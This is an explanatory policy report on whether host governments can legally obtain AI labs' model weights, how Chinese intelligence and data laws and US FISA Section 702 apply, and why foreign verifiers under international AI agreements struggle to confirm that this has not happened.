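# Host-government legal access to AI labs and the limits of foreign verification

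## What would a foreign verifier have to confirm?

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The company that trained it (the "lab") normally guards the weights closely. But every lab is subject to some state's laws, and many states can order companies on their territory to help their intelligence services, often in secret. Host-government access means that such a state obtains the weights of a lab under its authority.

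Researchers who design international agreements on AI often count on states to keep model weights secure. A country that joined such an agreement would want to check that the others were doing so. It could ask whether a foreign lab protects its weights well, and perhaps get an honest answer. Whether the lab's own government already has a copy is a separate question, and what a verifier would have to confirm depends largely on the agreement's wording.

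### Weights and copies

Training adjusts a model's numbers in small steps until the model does well on a huge body of text and other data. The finished numbers hold what the model has learned. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of these numbers, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary.

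Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense, as well as the research and data collection behind it. To run the model, they then need only chips and the architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights, which are discrete digital files that a lab can gather on a few secured servers, from the know-how behind them, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

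That makes weights easier to guard. It also means that one act of copying gets everything. Take a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte. The file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits, or 10 billion bits, per second moves it in

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds,

a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the size and the time double. A lab could slow this down: RAND recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world, and at one megabit per second the same transfer would take about 93 days. But a terabyte also fits on a drive the size of a wallet, and if the lab itself hands over the drive, the network does not come into it.

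Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The model runs as before, customers notice nothing, and an inspector who counts the lab's copies gets the same number as the week before. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains in the store, but copying a file removes nothing they could measure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models whose developers publish the weights, which it likens to encryption rather than to centrifuges. A lab can guard weights it keeps private, but once a copy gets out, the same comparison applies. Partly for this reason, much research on verifying AI agreements starts from chips, which are physical objects that a state can count and control, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out.

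### Who checks whom

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. It calls the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover, and the state or institution that assesses it the Verifier. Here the Prover is the host government, which has legal authority over a lab, its staff or the servers that hold its weights. A lab may have several hosts if its offices and servers are in different countries. The Verifier is a foreign state or an international body.

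States can accept verification that leaves some doubt. Testifying in 1988 about a missile treaty with the Soviet Union, US Secretary of State George Shultz said, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he still supported the treaty. How much doubt states will accept depends on how much a hidden violation could harm them. Harack and colleagues note that states agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. States considered chemical weapons more useful in war, and for decades did not agree to a ban on them, until they had worked out how to verify compliance. If governments come to regard advanced AI as decisive, they will presumably treat it more like chemical weapons.

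A host government can get model weights in two ordinary ways. Access is compelled when a law or an official order requires the company to give it. Access is voluntary when the company gives it without a binding order, under a contract, a testing arrangement or an informal request. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since a company that depends on government contracts or export licenses may not feel free to refuse a request. It still matters to a verifier, because a legal order normally leaves a document that an informal request may not.

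Governments also sometimes take what they want by force. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country and held at gunpoint any employees who resisted. RAND includes the episode in its catalog of ways an attacker might reach model weights. Neither "compelled" nor "voluntary" describes this kind of access well, and no one could have predicted it from reading Myanmar's laws.

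### Why the host is not an ordinary thief

Most work on protecting weights focuses on outsiders and disloyal employees. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, from guessed passwords to military takeover. A few of them apply to a host government. RAND lists legal leverage over an organization and access approved by its leaders, and notes that governments may require suppliers, by law or by secret agreement, to undermine their own products. Its example of approved access is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic under court authorization.

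RAND recommends that labs keep fewer copies of their model weights, give fewer people access to them and run insider-threat programs. These defenses depend on the lab wanting to keep the intruder out, and they work better if the police are on the lab's side. When the intruder is the host government, the lab may not want to keep it out, and the police may not help the lab.

The host government writes the law, so an act that would be theft for anyone else can be lawful for its own agencies. It controls the territory, so it can send officers to the building or stop staff at the border. It can also issue a nondisclosure order, which makes it an offense for employees to reveal that the company received a government demand. Under the company's insider-threat program, an engineer who copies the weights on instructions from its lawyers is doing his job. The host is also often the party that promised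 other states that the weights would be safe.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a leak as any unauthorized access, public or not. A handover to the host government under a valid order is authorized under domestic law and in the lab's own records, but a treaty partner may see it as the kind of leak the agreement was supposed to prevent. If an agreement forbids "unauthorized access" without saying whose authorization counts, the host will interpret it in its own favor.

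A further problem is that the authority a government needs to bind its labs to an agreement is much the same authority that lets it demand their model weights. No treaty drafting can remove this problem. In the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, for example, each party undertakes to respect limits on training and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to exceed them. A government that could not give orders to its labs could not enforce those limits.

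### Three promises

"Keep the weights secure" can mean several things. An agreement might contain any of these promises, or a mixture:

(a) the state keeps the weights from third parties, such as criminals, terrorists and other states;

(b) the state keeps the weights within the lab;

(c) the state limits what it does itself with advanced AI.

If a state has promised only to keep weights from third parties, its intelligence service can take a copy without breaking the agreement, unless the text counts the state's contractors or allied services as third parties and the copy is passed on to them. But there is then one more copy to protect, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Governments do not always protect sensitive data well. One of RAND's examples is the US Office of Personnel Management, where attackers based in China used a credential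 stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of background-check records. The verifier therefore has reason to ask about a government copy even where the agreement allows one, because it cannot judge how well an undeclared copy is protected. The host has a reason not to answer, since showing how and where it guards the file would help anyone who wanted to steal it. Harack and colleagues call this general problem the transparency-security tradeoff.

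The promise to keep weights within the lab is much stricter. A government copy breaks it as soon as the copy exists, even if nobody ever runs the model, and whether the lab handed it over willingly or under an order. The drafters would have to define where the lab ends, including whether servers rented from a cloud company and government testers working on the lab's premises count as inside. Verification can also break the promise. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors to carry storage devices or data out of a training facility, yet it also obliges states to give the treaty's technical body saved copies of a monitored model on request, including the final one. That may be a sensible rule for a treaty about training, but a state could not combine it with a promise that weights never leave the lab unless the promise made an exception for the inspectors.

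To confirm this promise, a verifier would have to establish that something did not happen. Harack and colleagues think that controls on data are possible in theory, but they call it "extremely difficult" to demonstrate credibly that data has not been copied. Of the three promises, host access threatens this one most directly, and a verifier is least likely to get a satisfactory answer about it.

Holding a lab's weights does not violate a rule that limits only what the state does with AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues consists mostly of such rules. It bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and further training of an existing model above 10^23. A host that obtained a lab's weights and only stored them would stay within both limits. It would be in breach if it trained the model further with more than 10^23 operations, say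 on military data, just as it would if the lab did the training. Baker and colleagues give another example, a restriction on frontier models (the most capable of their time) specialized for military purposes. Under such rules, the verifier mainly has to monitor use, and learning that the state has access to the weights serves as a warning.

However, small-scale use can escape notice. Baker and colleagues focus on computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they acknowledge that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. The one-terabyte model from the example above would fit into the memory of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together hold 1,280 gigabytes and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft treaty requires monitoring only for larger clusters. An intelligence service could not serve millions of users with this hardware, but it could query the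 model all day. It would probably do so in its own building, which is one reason to agree with *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that checks on government and military data centers could matter more than checks on commercial ones.

### Permitted, possible, actual

Public argument about host access tends to conflate three claims: that the law permits a government to demand the weights, that the government is able to get them, and that it has already got them. If a government has got the weights, it was evidently able to, but hardly anything else about one claim follows from another. Officials may never have made a demand that a statute permits, and soldiers may take the weights without legal authority. A broad legal power may also fail in practice, for instance if the lab's only readable copy is on servers abroad and so are the staff who could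 fetch it.

The legal claim is the one a verifier can examine best, because it can read statutes and published judgments and hire local lawyers to explain them. Secret orders and secret interpretations of public texts limit what it can learn this way. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can show its laws and even its record of enforcing them, but would have great difficulty showing that it was not taking hidden actions that overrode them. Legal research can therefore establish that a government has legal access to a lab, but it is weaker evidence that a government lacks it.

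A foreign verifier could partly check whether the host government is able to get a lab's weights. With the host's cooperation, it could learn where the servers are, who has the passwords and encryption keys, and which countries those people live in. It could also look for anything that would stop a determined government. If the lab's people and machines are all in one country and there is no strong evidence of such an obstacle, it is reasonable to assume that the government there can get the weights if it wants them badly enough. That ability does not show whether the government has tried.

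A promise to keep weights within the lab is broken if the host government actually gains access to them, and the claim that this has not happened is the one a foreign verifier is worst placed to examine. The claim does pass the test that Harack and colleagues set for being verifiable in theory, which is that a violation would produce evidence that could reach the verifier. A handover would leave perhaps an order or a log entry, and certainly a few people who know about it. But the host and the lab hold nearly all of this evidence, and both may have reasons, or a legal duty, to keep quiet. The verifier could confirm access from a single authentic document but could not rule it out from any number of clean logs, because the copy may have left by a route that the logs do not cover.

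Arms inspectors have long dealt with this asymmetry. They check what a state declares and look for signs of what it has left out. Where a program needs a scarce input, they also subtract the known uses from the total supply, and the remainder limits how much the state could be hiding. The first two methods can be applied to weights, with difficulty, because a host can declare its copy and an informer can reveal an undeclared one. The third works for chips, as long as nobody makes them in secret. It does not work for weights, because there is no known total of copies to subtract from. An inspector who has accounted for every copy the lab declares still does not know how many others exist, if any.

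## What can Chinese law require of an AI lab?

China publishes the laws that oblige companies to help its intelligence services, so foreign verifiers can read them. The best known is the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which the National People's Congress passed in June 2017 and amended in April 2018. It gave intelligence work in the People's Republic its first official authorization, according to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. None of the law's 32 articles mentions AI models, but the powers they grant extend to files of any kind.

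### Published and unpublished weights

These laws make no difference for some of the best Chinese models, because the labs publish the weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and a month later it was the leading open-weight model, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Chinese intelligence officers can download the weights like anyone else. It would make no sense to promise to keep such weights within the lab, and a verifier would only have to monitor what the state does with them.

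Alibaba, by contrast, kept the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max private when it launched the model in mid-November, as Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. The government would need the company's help to get them, or a way to get them without it. The same is true of versions a lab has not published, such as the next model in training or a copy without the safety training. Moonshot's weights were also private until it published them, and an agency that obtained them earlier would have had time to study the model before other governments could.

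### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which foreign governments quote most often, obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to protect any secrets they know about that work. Article 14 gives agencies doing intelligence work the power to require the necessary help from "any relevant department, organization or citizen", in the wording of China Justice Observer, a legal information site.

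Article 5 of the law lists these agencies by type, without naming them: the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. The state security organs are the Ministry of State Security, which is China's main civilian intelligence service, and its local bureaus.

Several articles limit the agencies' powers, at least on paper. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations. Article 19 forbids officers from exceeding their powers or disclosing trade secrets, and Article 31 provides for punishment if they do. People and organizations that lose property by helping should receive compensation under Article 25. A lab could cite these provisions, but none gives it a right to refuse.

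Article 16 comes closest to describing a handover of model weights. With approval and after showing their credentials, officers may enter restricted places, question people, and consult or take relevant files, materials and items. A file of weights easily fits that description. Article 17 also lets them use or requisition an organization's vehicles, communication equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment there if necessary. An agency could arguably use this power to run the model in the lab's own data center instead of removing the file. Officers must return what they requisition and pay for any damage, but these rules suit a car or an office better than a file, because an agency that returns a hard drive may still have a copy of its contents.

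Two other articles allow access that the lab's managers might never learn about. Article 15 permits "technical reconnaissance measures", a term that covers interception and covert surveillance, after strict approval procedures. Article 12 allows agencies to establish cooperative relations with individuals, who could include an engineer with access to the weights, and entrust work to them.

China's National Intelligence Law penalizes obstruction and leaks, but it sets no fine for a company that simply declines to help. If someone obstructs lawful intelligence work, Article 28 allows the agency to recommend that the person's employer discipline them, and allows state security or the police to issue a warning or detain them for up to 15 days. Serious cases can lead to prosecution. Article 29 provides similar penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work.

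### Parallel duties in other laws

Three other laws impose similar duties, and two of them deal specifically with data. The Cybersecurity Law's duty is now in Article 30, though older commentary cites it as Article 28. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes the amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026.

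| Law | What a company must do | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017), Articles 7 and 14 | Support intelligence work and keep its secrets | No fine; detention or prosecution for obstruction |
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 35 | Cooperate when police or state security agencies obtain data for national security or criminal cases | Fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
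| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023), Articles 8, 26 and 32 | Assist counter-espionage work, let officers consult and take documents and data, and answer truthfully | The Data Security Law's fines, for refusing to hand over data |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025), Article 30 | Give police and state security agencies technical support and assistance | No specific fine in CSET's translation |

The Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", which it defines as owners and managers of networks and providers of network services, so it covers practically any AI lab. The fines are small for such a company. A fine of 500,000 yuan is about $74,000 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. A lab that feared no other consequence could treat the fines as a business expense.

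Official summaries sometimes overstate what these laws require. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a bulletin for American companies, describes the Cybersecurity Law as requiring that Chinese intelligence services have access to data stored in China. Article 30 requires technical help with lawful activities to protect national security or investigate crimes, not general access to data, though the two may amount to the same thing in practice. The Center tells readers not to rely on the bulletin for legal analysis. The bulletin also lists the National Security Law of 2015, which requires citizens and private organizations to help the government with security matters when ordered. That duty is broader than intelligence work and could matter if an agency wanted the weights for another purpose.

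### A demand for unreleased weights

Suppose a lab in Shanghai has trained a model that is unusually good at hacking and decided not to release it, but the city's state security bureau wants the weights.

The bureau could rely on Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law, which does not require a judge's approval or even a written order. If it can connect the demand to a counter-espionage task, it could also use the Counter-Espionage Law's power to take data, with approval from the head of a city-level bureau. In either case, the agency can decide without outside approval.

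The lab's lawyers might question whether a model has anything to do with intelligence work, a term that the National Intelligence Law does not define. They could point to Article 11, which directs agencies to collect information on foreign-backed activities that endanger China's security. A company's own software is not information of that kind. The bureau could answer that Article 22 directs agencies to use scientific and technological means to better identify, screen and analyze intelligence, and that the model is such a means. Article 2 also supports the bureau's case, since it includes economic and social development among the interests that intelligence work protects. The lawyers seem unlikely to win this argument, or even to have a forum in which to make it.

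A lab that complies may have to do more than copy a file. The lab normally encrypts its stored weights, so the bureau would need the key to make much use of them. The bureau would also want the architecture, the software that runs the model and perhaps a few days of an engineer's time. Both "support, assistance and cooperation" and the "technical support" in the Cybersecurity Law can cover all of this.

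A lab that thinks the demand is unlawful can complain under Article 27 of the National Intelligence Law, which gives any individual or organization the right to report officers who exceed their powers. The authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and report the result to the complainant, and no one may retaliate. But the article does not suspend the demand during the investigation, so the bureau would have its copy by the time a complaint succeeded. The article also does not mention a court. Cory (2026), a specialist in data policy, says in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that China has no independent judiciary able to review state access to data.

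Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires the lab to protect the secrets of intelligence work and lists no exceptions, even for telling its lawyers or investors. It is unclear how far this secrecy extends. Chinese rules now also protect "work secrets", which fall short of state secrets but could have harmful effects if disclosed. *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a report on the law by the Swedish National China Centre, finds that this category adds to the uncertainty.

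A foreign verifier who asked the lab about the demand would run into two more laws:

- Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without government approval. Cory notes that this applies to all data, however harmless, and that the fine can reach 5 million yuan. That is ten times the maximum for refusing to give data to China's own agencies. Whether a treaty inspector counts as a foreign law enforcement authority is uncertain, but a cautious lab would ask for approval first.
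- The Counter-Espionage Law, since its revision in 2023, treats as possible espionage the handling of any documents, data, materials or items related to national security interests. As the National Counterintelligence and Security Center points out, it does not define these terms. An employee who showed an inspector the record of a transfer would risk an espionage charge.

Such a record may well exist, because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep their network logs for at least six months. But the logs stay with the lab, which may delete them after that.

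Under an agreement, China could approve in advance the disclosures that inspectors need and exempt employees who speak to them from prosecution. The lab could then answer questions about its security without breaking Article 36. China is much less likely to also release the lab from its duty to keep intelligence work secret, and that duty would prevent the lab from disclosing that it had handed something over to the government.

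### How far does the duty reach?

Most of the public argument about these laws concerns Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company whose network equipment several governments distrusted. The company commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, sets out its four main claims:

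- No law empowers the authorities to demand that Huawei put backdoors (hidden ways in) into its equipment.
- Chinese law protects the legitimate interests of businesses against intelligence agencies.
- Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China are beyond the territorial reach of the National Intelligence Law.
- The authorities can demand help with counter-terrorism and counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals.

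Chinese officials made a similar argument. Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, acknowledged in March 2019 that organizations and citizens must assist intelligence work, but said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad. Huawei said that nobody had ever asked it to do intelligence work for any government. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) compares that denial with the wording of Article 7.

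Some independent scholars also read the law narrowly. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, doubts that the legislature meant Article 7 to require active participation in gathering information. He points out that the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own and that the penalties apply only to obstruction. Help must also be "in accordance with law", so limits in other statutes, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, may apply. The blog post *Huawei* reproduces remarks by Donald Clarke, who says that his colleague Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei.

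Clarke, of George Washington University, was not persuaded by Zhong Lun and wrote a reply, which Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reported under the headline claim that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor. American officials took a similar view. When the Federal Communications Commission (2020) confirmed its decision to treat Huawei as a security threat, it cited Chinese laws that oblige the company to cooperate. A December 2020 Department of Homeland Security advisory, quoted by Cory, warned that Chinese firms running data centers may have to share data secretly with the Chinese government even where foreign law forbids it. Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), published within weeks of the law's adoption, called its obligations "ill-defined and open-ended."

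Critics also questioned how independent Zhong Lun's advice was. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, an article from a Czech research project on China, noted that one of the lawyers who wrote the opinion was a Communist Party member whom the party had honored as an outstanding lawyer. Huawei had Clifford Chance, a London firm, review the opinion and then cited that review as support. Clifford Chance stated that its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law, but also that it found Zhong Lun's analysis sound.

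Much of this dispute matters little for AI labs. Installing a backdoor means altering a product and deceiving customers, and Huawei's lawyers could fairly say that no statute mentions it. Copying an existing file is a far more ordinary request, and Article 16 comes close to describing it. The argument about territory does not help a lab whose staff and servers are in China. Even lawyers who discussed Huawei's position with Yang thought the company would find it especially difficult to refuse a request for data stored in China, and Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, said it could not refuse.

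Daum's reading would help a lab more, since handing over weights is certainly active participation. But he does not think a company could meaningfully resist a direct request from the security services. Cory accepts that Daum may be right about Article 7, but considers the question secondary because no court could hold an agency to the narrower reading. They disagree about what the legislature intended, but expect much the same outcome if the security services make a demand.

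Yang found no public example of a company that had resisted such a request, except by leaving China. A partner at a Chinese law firm, who did not want to be named, told her that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun's spokesperson replied that such cases are rare, so a lack of published precedent is normal. This is possible, but companies may also have complied without a dispute, and an outsider could not tell which explanation is right.

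### Influence without an order

A company may also give access without an order, because it depends on the state in other ways. Sinopsis argues that in China practice matters more than the law, and that the intelligence law only wrote down what the security services could already expect of people. In its view, governments cite the statute because this is easier than explaining the political system or revealing classified evidence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) similarly concludes that the party uses law to wield power and departs from it when it gets in the way.

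China's Company Law provides for Chinese Communist Party organizations inside companies, and many companies have them. The Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, has an internal party committee. *TikTok's Identity Crisis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) explains that no law or regulation specifies what such a committee does, so its role is a matter of speculation. It could pass on a request for model weights, or it could just hold study sessions and social events.

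The University of Technology Sydney's *Huawei* concludes that private firms have largely co-opted their party branches to serve commercial interests. It also reports that the number of private firms with party committees fell by about 400,000, or 21 percent, between 2017 and 2019. But a committee that normally helps the business may still take instructions in an exceptional case, such as a request for the weights of a leading model.

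The government can also seek access to a lab through state investors. In 2021 a state investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main operating company in China and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A director can ask what the company is training, how it stores the weights, and who has access to them. A 1 percent stake does not entitle its owner to a copy of the weights, but the company's managers may hesitate to refuse an investor who represents the state.

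Regulators can apply pressure more directly. Companies that want to offer a chatbot to the public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, after a security assessment. Officials can test the model's answers and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms and to give inspectors technical support. The process gives officials a fairly good idea of which labs have models worth asking for, although it does not amount to depositing the weights with the state, and a model that a lab keeps for internal use may never go through it.

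Cory describes the regulator as both a state agency and a party body. It is listed among the institutions under the party's Central Committee, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that governs it. It can open a cybersecurity review on its own initiative without disclosing the facts behind its concerns, as it did in 2023 with the American chipmaker Micron. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, a company that commits the most serious violations can be fined 10 million yuan and lose its license, and a responsible manager can be fined up to 1 million yuan. A lab that refused an informal request for its weights would have to consider that an inspection might follow, and no document would need to connect the inspection to the request.

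If this picture is right, repealing Article 7 would do little to reassure a verifier, because the agencies could still ask and the labs would still have reasons to agree. But changing the limits on what labs can disclose could make a real difference, because Article 36 of the Data Security Law and the secrecy rules stop a lab from answering a foreign inspector's questions, even if its managers would like to.

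### What is known to have happened

Chinese authorities have obtained sensitive data from companies. In the best-known case, Yahoo gave them information about the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Because this happened long before the National Intelligence Law, it supports the view that the agencies did not need that law to get data from companies. But the case involved only one user's records, and it became public because there was a trial. If an agency took a lab's weights, there would not have to be a trial, so the public might not find out.

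Since September 2021, another set of rules has required companies to routinely send the state valuable technical information. A company that learns of a security flaw in its network products must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the rules also cover foreign companies operating in China, and forbid companies to publish a flaw or share it abroad until the authorities have assessed it. The ministry therefore often learns of a flaw while most users are still exposed to it.

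The ministry enforces the duty. In late 2021 engineers at Alibaba's cloud division discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, software used by companies worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it, as is normal practice in their profession. They did not promptly tell the ministry, which suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the division for six months. Alibaba also develops Qwen4-Max.

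It is harder to show what happens to the reports afterwards. In its bulletin, the Center says only that Chinese authorities might exploit flaws before the public learns of them. The Center interprets the rules as requiring companies to report flaws in their own systems as well as in the products they sell. A lab that found a flaw in the software guarding its weights would therefore have to tell the state, perhaps before it had finished the repair. The report could then help an agency copy the weights without asking the lab for them.

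The reporting rules are public and apply to every company in the same way, so an outside verifier can be confident that reports reach the ministry without seeing any of them. The laws that could cover weights, such as the intelligence law, work case by case. Neither the Center nor Cory gives an example of a Chinese agency obtaining a lab's unpublished weights, but both were writing about data in general, so this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Cory also stresses that nothing in Chinese law would reveal such access.

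## What can American surveillance law require of an AI lab?

American agencies have a number of separate surveillance powers, each of which covers only certain targets, companies and kinds of information. The United States has no general law like Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges every organization to help the intelligence services. The most famous of the American powers is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), partly because European courts have objected to it. Congress wrote these laws with phone calls, emails and documents in mind, and none of them mentions model weights, so how they would apply to weights has to be inferred from their wording.

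### How Section 702 works

Congress passed FISA in 1978 to regulate surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. Under its original rules, the government needs a separate court order for each target. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners abroad whose communications American companies carry or store. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the procedure, which has five steps:

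1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It contains rules for choosing targets, for limiting what agencies keep about Americans and for searching the results. It does not have to name the buildings or equipment involved.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. In urgent cases the officials can start first and submit it within seven days.
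3. The agencies choose the targets themselves. A target must be someone they reasonably believe to be outside the United States, and must not be a "US person", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the country.
4. The two officials send a company a directive, which is a written order to help. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the company must immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition", and do so in a way that keeps the surveillance secret. The government pays it at the going rate.
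5. The company complies or challenges the directive before the court. If it simply refuses, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold it in contempt.

The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the privacy news site anoni.net.

The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute at New York University, puts the fine for refusal at $250,000 a day or more. One day's fine would be over three times the maximum for a refusal under China's Data Security Law, and a year at the lowest rate would cost $91 million. A leading lab could afford that, but the court could also raise the fine.

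### After the repeal

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. Congress extended it twice for short periods in the spring of 2026 but could not agree on a longer renewal, and an automatic repeal took effect on June 12. The surveillance continued under new certifications that the court had approved on March 17. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing orders, authorizations and directives stay in force until they expire. That allows collection until about March 17, 2027.

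Companies that hold a directive must still obey it, and the law still protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Yahoo tested a similar rule in 2008 by refusing to obey a directive after the law that preceded Section 702 had expired. The court ruled that the directive was still valid and ordered Yahoo to comply. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that advocates on all sides expected new challenges to fail as well.

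It is less clear whether the government could now serve a first directive on a lab that had none in June. The government could argue that the March authorization is still in force and that directives are the normal way to carry it out. The lab could reply that Congress preserved the directives already issued but repealed the power to issue more.

Congress had not restored Section 702 by December 4, 2026. In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked it to do so, and supporters planned to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Supporters wanted to finish before the newly elected Congress took office because they expected it to insist on changes. Most of the dispute is about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for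 Americans' messages. A warrant requirement would not change what a company has to hand over, but at least one bill would also narrow the definition of the companies that can receive directives, which could matter to AI labs.

If Congress passes nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target after March 2027. But in June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. A verifier should therefore not assume that this kind of collection has ended just because the statute has expired.

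### Is an AI lab a "provider"?

Only an "electronic communication service provider" can receive a directive. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section applies this term to telephone companies, services that let users send or receive messages, remote computing services, and other communication services with access to messages in transit or in storage. Officers, employees and agents of these companies also count, so the government could apparently address a directive to a single engineer.

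The U.S. Code's *Definitions For Chapter* defines a remote computing service as one that offers computer storage or processing to the public. Cloud companies clearly do this, and a chatbot company seems to as well, since it processes what users type and stores their conversations.

The definition used to have a gap. In 2022 an unidentified company persuaded the surveillance court that one of its services was not covered, and the government lost its appeal in 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order* made redacted versions of both rulings public. The service was a data center, according to sources cited in NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*, and it fell outside the definition because it did not let users send or receive messages. The blog emptywheel noted that the company seemed to accept directives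 for another of its services. The appeals court held that the definition applies to each service separately. By that logic, a lab could be a provider when it runs a chatbot but not when it trains a model for its own use.

The company's victory lasted until April 2024, when Congress extended the definition to any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to transmit or store communications. *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024), an analysis by the American law firm ZwillGen, described an earlier version of the change as an effort to overrule the two decisions.

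Congress exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities, which gives an idea of how far the new wording might otherwise reach. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in a statement printed in the Congressional Record (2024), called the change a technical modification to close a critical intelligence gap. Critics objected that a company no longer has to be in the communications business to receive a directive. Others thought the change was small, because the company must still be able to get at foreigners' communications. In May 2024 the Brennan Center and other groups asked the government to reveal which type of provider the new wording was meant for, so that Congress could write a narrower definition. [Supporters of the change could answer that naming it would tell targets which services to avoid.]

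Under the wider definition, a data center is very likely a provider, and so is a lab that offers a chatbot to the public. A lab that only trained models for its own use would have a better case that it is not a provider, because it is hard to say what service it provides and to whom. The definition expired with Section 702 but still governs the directives that remain in force. The same wording remains in a separate part of the U.S. Code that protects companies from lawsuits when they assist the government.

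### Are weights something Section 702 can collect?

A lab that counts as a provider can receive a directive, but the directive must concern a lawful target. A lab incorporated in the United States is a US person, so it cannot be the target. The law also forbids agencies from targeting a foreigner abroad when their real purpose is to target a particular person in the United States, and FISA counts companies as persons. An agency that targeted a British engineer in a lab's London office to get the weights from the lab's California headquarters would probably break this rule.

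Ordinarily, an agency would tell a chatbot company to hand over a foreign suspect's conversations, which do not include the model's weights. But if a thief abroad stored an American lab's stolen weights in an American cloud account, the agency could collect them along with everything else in the account. It would not have to ask the lab for anything, although the rules on information about US persons would limit what it could do with the weights.

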